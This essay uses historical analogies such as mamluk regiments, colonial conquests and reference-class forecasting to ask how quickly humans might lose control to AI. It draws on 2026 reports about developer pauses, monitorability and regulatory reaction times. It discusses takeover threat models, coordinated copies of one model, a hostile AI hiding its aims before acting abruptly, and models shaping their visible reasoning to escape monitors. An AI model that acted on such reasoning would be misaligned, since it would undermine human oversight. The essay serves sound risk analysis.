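The usual argument for relying on past cases is that people are bad at forecasting from their own plans. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team that expected to finish writing a textbook for Israeli schools in about two years. He asked one member, an expert on school curricula, how long similar teams had taken. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He had not thought of those teams when he made his own estimate, and the textbook ended up taking eight years.

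Forecasts built from a mechanism are also sensitive to small errors. Suppose an AI takeover requires six steps. If each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of a takeover is 53%. If each has a 70% chance, it is 12%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step that has never happened is 70% or 90% likely.

But sometimes understanding the mechanism is a far better guide than past cases. Britain's largest conventional bomb of the Second World War weighed about ten tonnes and exploded with the force of roughly six or seven tonnes of TNT. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima weighed less than half as much and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes. Nobody could have predicted that from the history of explosives, but some physicists saw the possibility in 1939 because they understood how uranium atoms split. They could also test their reasoning before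 anyone built a bomb. Experiments in 1939 showed that a splitting atom releases enough neutrons to split others, and in 1942 a reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction.

Researchers can test some steps towards a loss of control to AI, such as whether AI speeds up AI research or can hide what it is doing. Other steps, such as whether governments would cooperate, depend on how people behave, and for those forecasters have to rely on past cases. So it makes sense to start from history and then adjust for how AI differs. Otherwise each side can pick the past cases that give the answer it wants, which some forecasters call "reference class tennis".

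### Copying and speed

A mamluk took ten to fifteen years to train, and Pizarro had only the 168 men he could recruit and ship, but a developer that has trained an AI model can run as many copies as its chips allow. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese article about a Google DeepMind research roadmap, gives the example of 1,000 copies of a human-level system that increase tenfold every year and reach 100 million after five years. A human population growing by 1% a year would need almost 1,200 years to increase that much. According to the article, 100 million copies that shared what they learned and thought 100 times faster than people would amount to a superintelligence, even if no single copy was smarter than a person.

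If copies of an AI worked 100 times faster than people, each would do about eight years of human work in a month. But much of what gives people power can't be sped up this way. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for concrete to set, permits to arrive or patients to recover, doing the rest 100 times faster makes the project only about twice as fast. If only a tenth is spent waiting, the project becomes about nine times as fast. Copying and speed therefore push towards a faster loss of control, but much more in programming or finance than in mining.

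Copying also makes a coordinated takeover easier. Human conspirators have to recruit one another, and each person they approach might report them. Most of Egypt's earlier mamluk regiments also had rivals that could oppose them. Copies of one model might have the same aims from the start, so they would not need to recruit one another and would have no reason to oppose one another. This makes a takeover more likely to be abrupt. But a dangerous flaw that researchers find in one copy is probably in all of them, so they would need to find it only once. Developers can also use a different company's model to check their own, much as a sultan could keep Kurdish cavalry as well as slave soldiers.

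### No neighbors to recover from

The western Roman court lost Africa, but the Roman government in Constantinople retook it a century later. When modern humans first settled at Grotte Mandrin, Neanderthals survived elsewhere and came back. AI systems already run in most countries, and they wouldn't need to travel to reach the others. That removes much of the delay that made conquering a whole region take so much longer than conquering one city.

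Countries that rely on the same AI system are more likely to lose control together. Suppose that each of ten countries has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI systems. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten lose control is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same system and it fails everywhere or nowhere, the chance is one in ten. The average number of countries that lose control is the same in both cases, but sharing a system creates a serious chance that no country is left to help the others.

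The real situation is somewhere in between. Several American and Chinese companies build advanced systems, but many of them use similar methods, and their systems may have similar faults.

A connected world also has an advantage that Atahualpa lacked, because news of a serious AI failure in one country would reach every other within hours. This makes early failures more useful as warnings. The worst case would be a system that caused no visible trouble until it could cause trouble everywhere.

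### Built, owned and still possible to withhold

People decide whether to train the next AI model, whereas the Aztecs didn't build Cortés's ships and the Neanderthals had no say in whether modern humans evolved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether its developers are willing or required to hold it back.

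This difference makes a slower loss of control, or none at all, more likely. Only the rulers who lost power to their servants had a similar choice. Al-Salih could have stopped buying boys for the Bahriyya at any time in the 1240s, but he never had an obvious reason to, because the soldiers were useful. By 1250 his son had a veteran regiment that he could neither trust nor safely dismiss.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. No incident had forced the delay; the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic had also paused some model launches. As an experiment, it promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research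 into more capable ones.

So at least one leading developer can still hold back a model even when doing so hurts it considerably, but it is harder to say how much difference that makes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of how AI progress might unfold. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports its estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

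| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians of very wide ranges and assume the waiting period applies for as long as progress is rapid. Lifland's longer waiting period would also have to start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements. Nobody can check the model against a past case, so the estimates mostly show what follows from its assumptions. But whatever the details, pausing one stage of the work delays the result very little if everything else continues.

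Rivals limit what one developer can do on its own. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A commenter there asked whether the six-week pause was a real sacrifice or a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders can't easily tell, though another commenter thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

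Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. They agree that people can still withhold AI but disagree about whether any one country can do so for long enough.

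### Life after defeat

Most people who lost control of their states survived. Roman landowners worked for Gothic kings, Tlaxcala kept some self-government under Spain, and the East India Company needed Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. Conquest could still be catastrophic, as in Mexico, but the new rulers usually wanted living subjects, and those subjects or their descendants could sometimes take control back. India became independent in 1947, 182 years after the Company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

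An AI system that could run its own mines, factories and power stations might not need people at all. In that respect, other species are a better comparison than conquerors, since Neanderthals died out and so could not recover. Losing control might therefore be more permanent than the history of states suggests, so passing the point of no return would matter more. The comparison is little help in judging how fast people would lose control.

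What people expect to happen to them after losing control may also indirectly affect how quickly they lose it. British monarchs gave up their remaining powers fairly quietly, perhaps partly because they expected to keep their palaces. If people expect to live comfortably under AI, they may likewise give up control gradually and without a fight. If they expect to die, they have strong reason to fight, and a hostile AI system would have more reason to hide its aims and then act quickly, which could make an abrupt loss of control more likely.

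### Evidence from 2026 on how fast AI is moving

A very fast loss of control would be most likely if AI systems began to improve themselves much faster than people could. Google DeepMind's safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

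Other statements seem to conflict with this. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

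Both of Google DeepMind's statements could be true. Suppose each year's progress takes 50% more research work than the year before, because the easy improvements have already been made. If AI tools raise the amount of work the lab can do by 50% a year, they are a major factor in its gains, but progress stays on its old trend. "Self-improvement" can also mean anything from AI that helps filter training data to AI that builds its successor alone. Amodei says AI can't yet build its successor alone, but may be able to soon.

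The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it was designed to measure the effect. It is good evidence that a runaway process hadn't begun at one leading lab by that autumn, but weaker evidence about the next few years. The work can only go so fast while people have to contribute to most code changes, and progress could speed up considerably if they no longer had to.

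Even a sudden jump in capabilities might change society slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Governing a country is a very open-ended task, so a loss of control, if it happens at all, is more likely to take decades.

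Slow institutions are reassuring only if they correct their mistakes with AI faster than they adopt it. A bank can hand its lending decisions to an AI system without asking a legislature, and its competitors may then feel they have to follow. To reverse this, a government has to draft a law, pass it and enforce it against companies that now depend on such systems. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform, and that society's resilience is the most neglected defense against the risks of AI.

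### Evidence from 2026 on oversight

People can respond only to what they notice, and undesirable behavior by AI may be getting harder to notice. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes tests of leading models at the UK AI Security Institute. An AI system is "monitorable" to the extent that an overseer can catch it doing something undesirable. The overseer is often another AI model that reads the system's actions, its written reasoning or both. The institute had warned in May that the properties this kind of oversight depends on were likely to weaken. By December, many of them were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

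Written reasoning is especially useful because it can reveal a plan before the system acts on it. The institute's article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. This is evidence about ability, and doesn't show that models hide their plans on their own initiative. But Taylor and colleagues mention recent incidents, one during the institute's own testing, in which AI systems did not behave as intended.

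Turanshah knew that the Bahriyya were dangerous, and landowners could see their rents fall. If overseers can no longer tell what an AI system is planning, they are more like Nokia's senior managers, who heard about the trouble with the company's software too late. A loss of control could then be abrupt for them even if AI progress got no faster.

### How many chances to correct

Chin and colleagues point out that an overseer with enough power can still lose control through too little "reaction time" or "reach". AI's speed could leave too little time to react, and its worldwide presence could put it beyond the overseer's reach. Reaction time is easier to quantify. If a decline takes *T* years and each complete response takes *R* years, those in charge can make at most *T*/*R* successive responses before the decline ends.

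A dynasty that declines over 60 years and can carry out a reform in 10 has time for six attempts. If the first reform fails, the court can see why and try something else. The European Union's AI Act took about 39 months from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. If AI took over most important decisions within 36 months and governments responded at that speed, lawmakers would still be finishing their first attempt when the transition ended.

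| Length of decline or transition | Time for one response | Complete attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 10 years (a dynasty's reform) | 6 |
| 3 years | 39 months (a law like the AI Act) | 0 |
| 3 years | 1 year (a hurried law) | 3 |
| 3 years | 3 months (an order under existing powers) | 12 |
| 30 years | 39 months (a law like the AI Act) | 9 |

If each attempt had a 30% chance of working and the attempts were independent, six attempts would give an 88% chance that at least one worked. They wouldn't be independent, because whoever blocked the first reform would probably try to block the second. But however good the law is, it makes no difference if no attempt is completed.

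The 39-month figure also understates how long regulation can take. The act's rules for general-purpose AI models didn't apply until August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and lawmakers had to add rules for a kind of system that the original draft barely covered. The figure also leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem. If that takes a year, a three-year transition leaves only 24 months to act.

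Slowing AI down gives lawmakers more time, but only a long delay makes much difference. If the 60- to 90-day waiting period added 3.5 to 5 months to a three-year transition, as in Lifland's estimate for white-collar work, the transition would last 39.5 to 41 months. At the speed of the AI Act, that is just long enough for one law. Lawmakers would need a transition of almost 20 years to get the six chances the dynasty had.

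Three years is only an assumption, and the whole comparison depends on it. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about how slowly organizations change, the transition could easily last 30 years. Lawmakers would then have nine chances, more than the invented dynasty had, even though its decline lasted twice as long.

Governments can also act much faster than they did on the AI Act. In March 1933 the US Congress passed an emergency banking law in a single day. But American banks had been failing for more than two years, and most of them had just closed, so nobody had to prove there was an emergency. Evidence of an emergency would probably be thinner and more disputed early in an AI transition.

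A government can avoid part of this problem by granting the powers before it needs them. Amodei proposes a law with a waiting period that an agency could lengthen substantially, and wants governments to be able to block dangerous training runs. Lifland also supports a power to block them, but expects bitter arguments over when to use it because the science of measuring these risks is still poor. With the law already in place, a response might take months instead of years. The agency would still need to notice the danger in time and have the power to stop systems that much of the economy might rely on by then.
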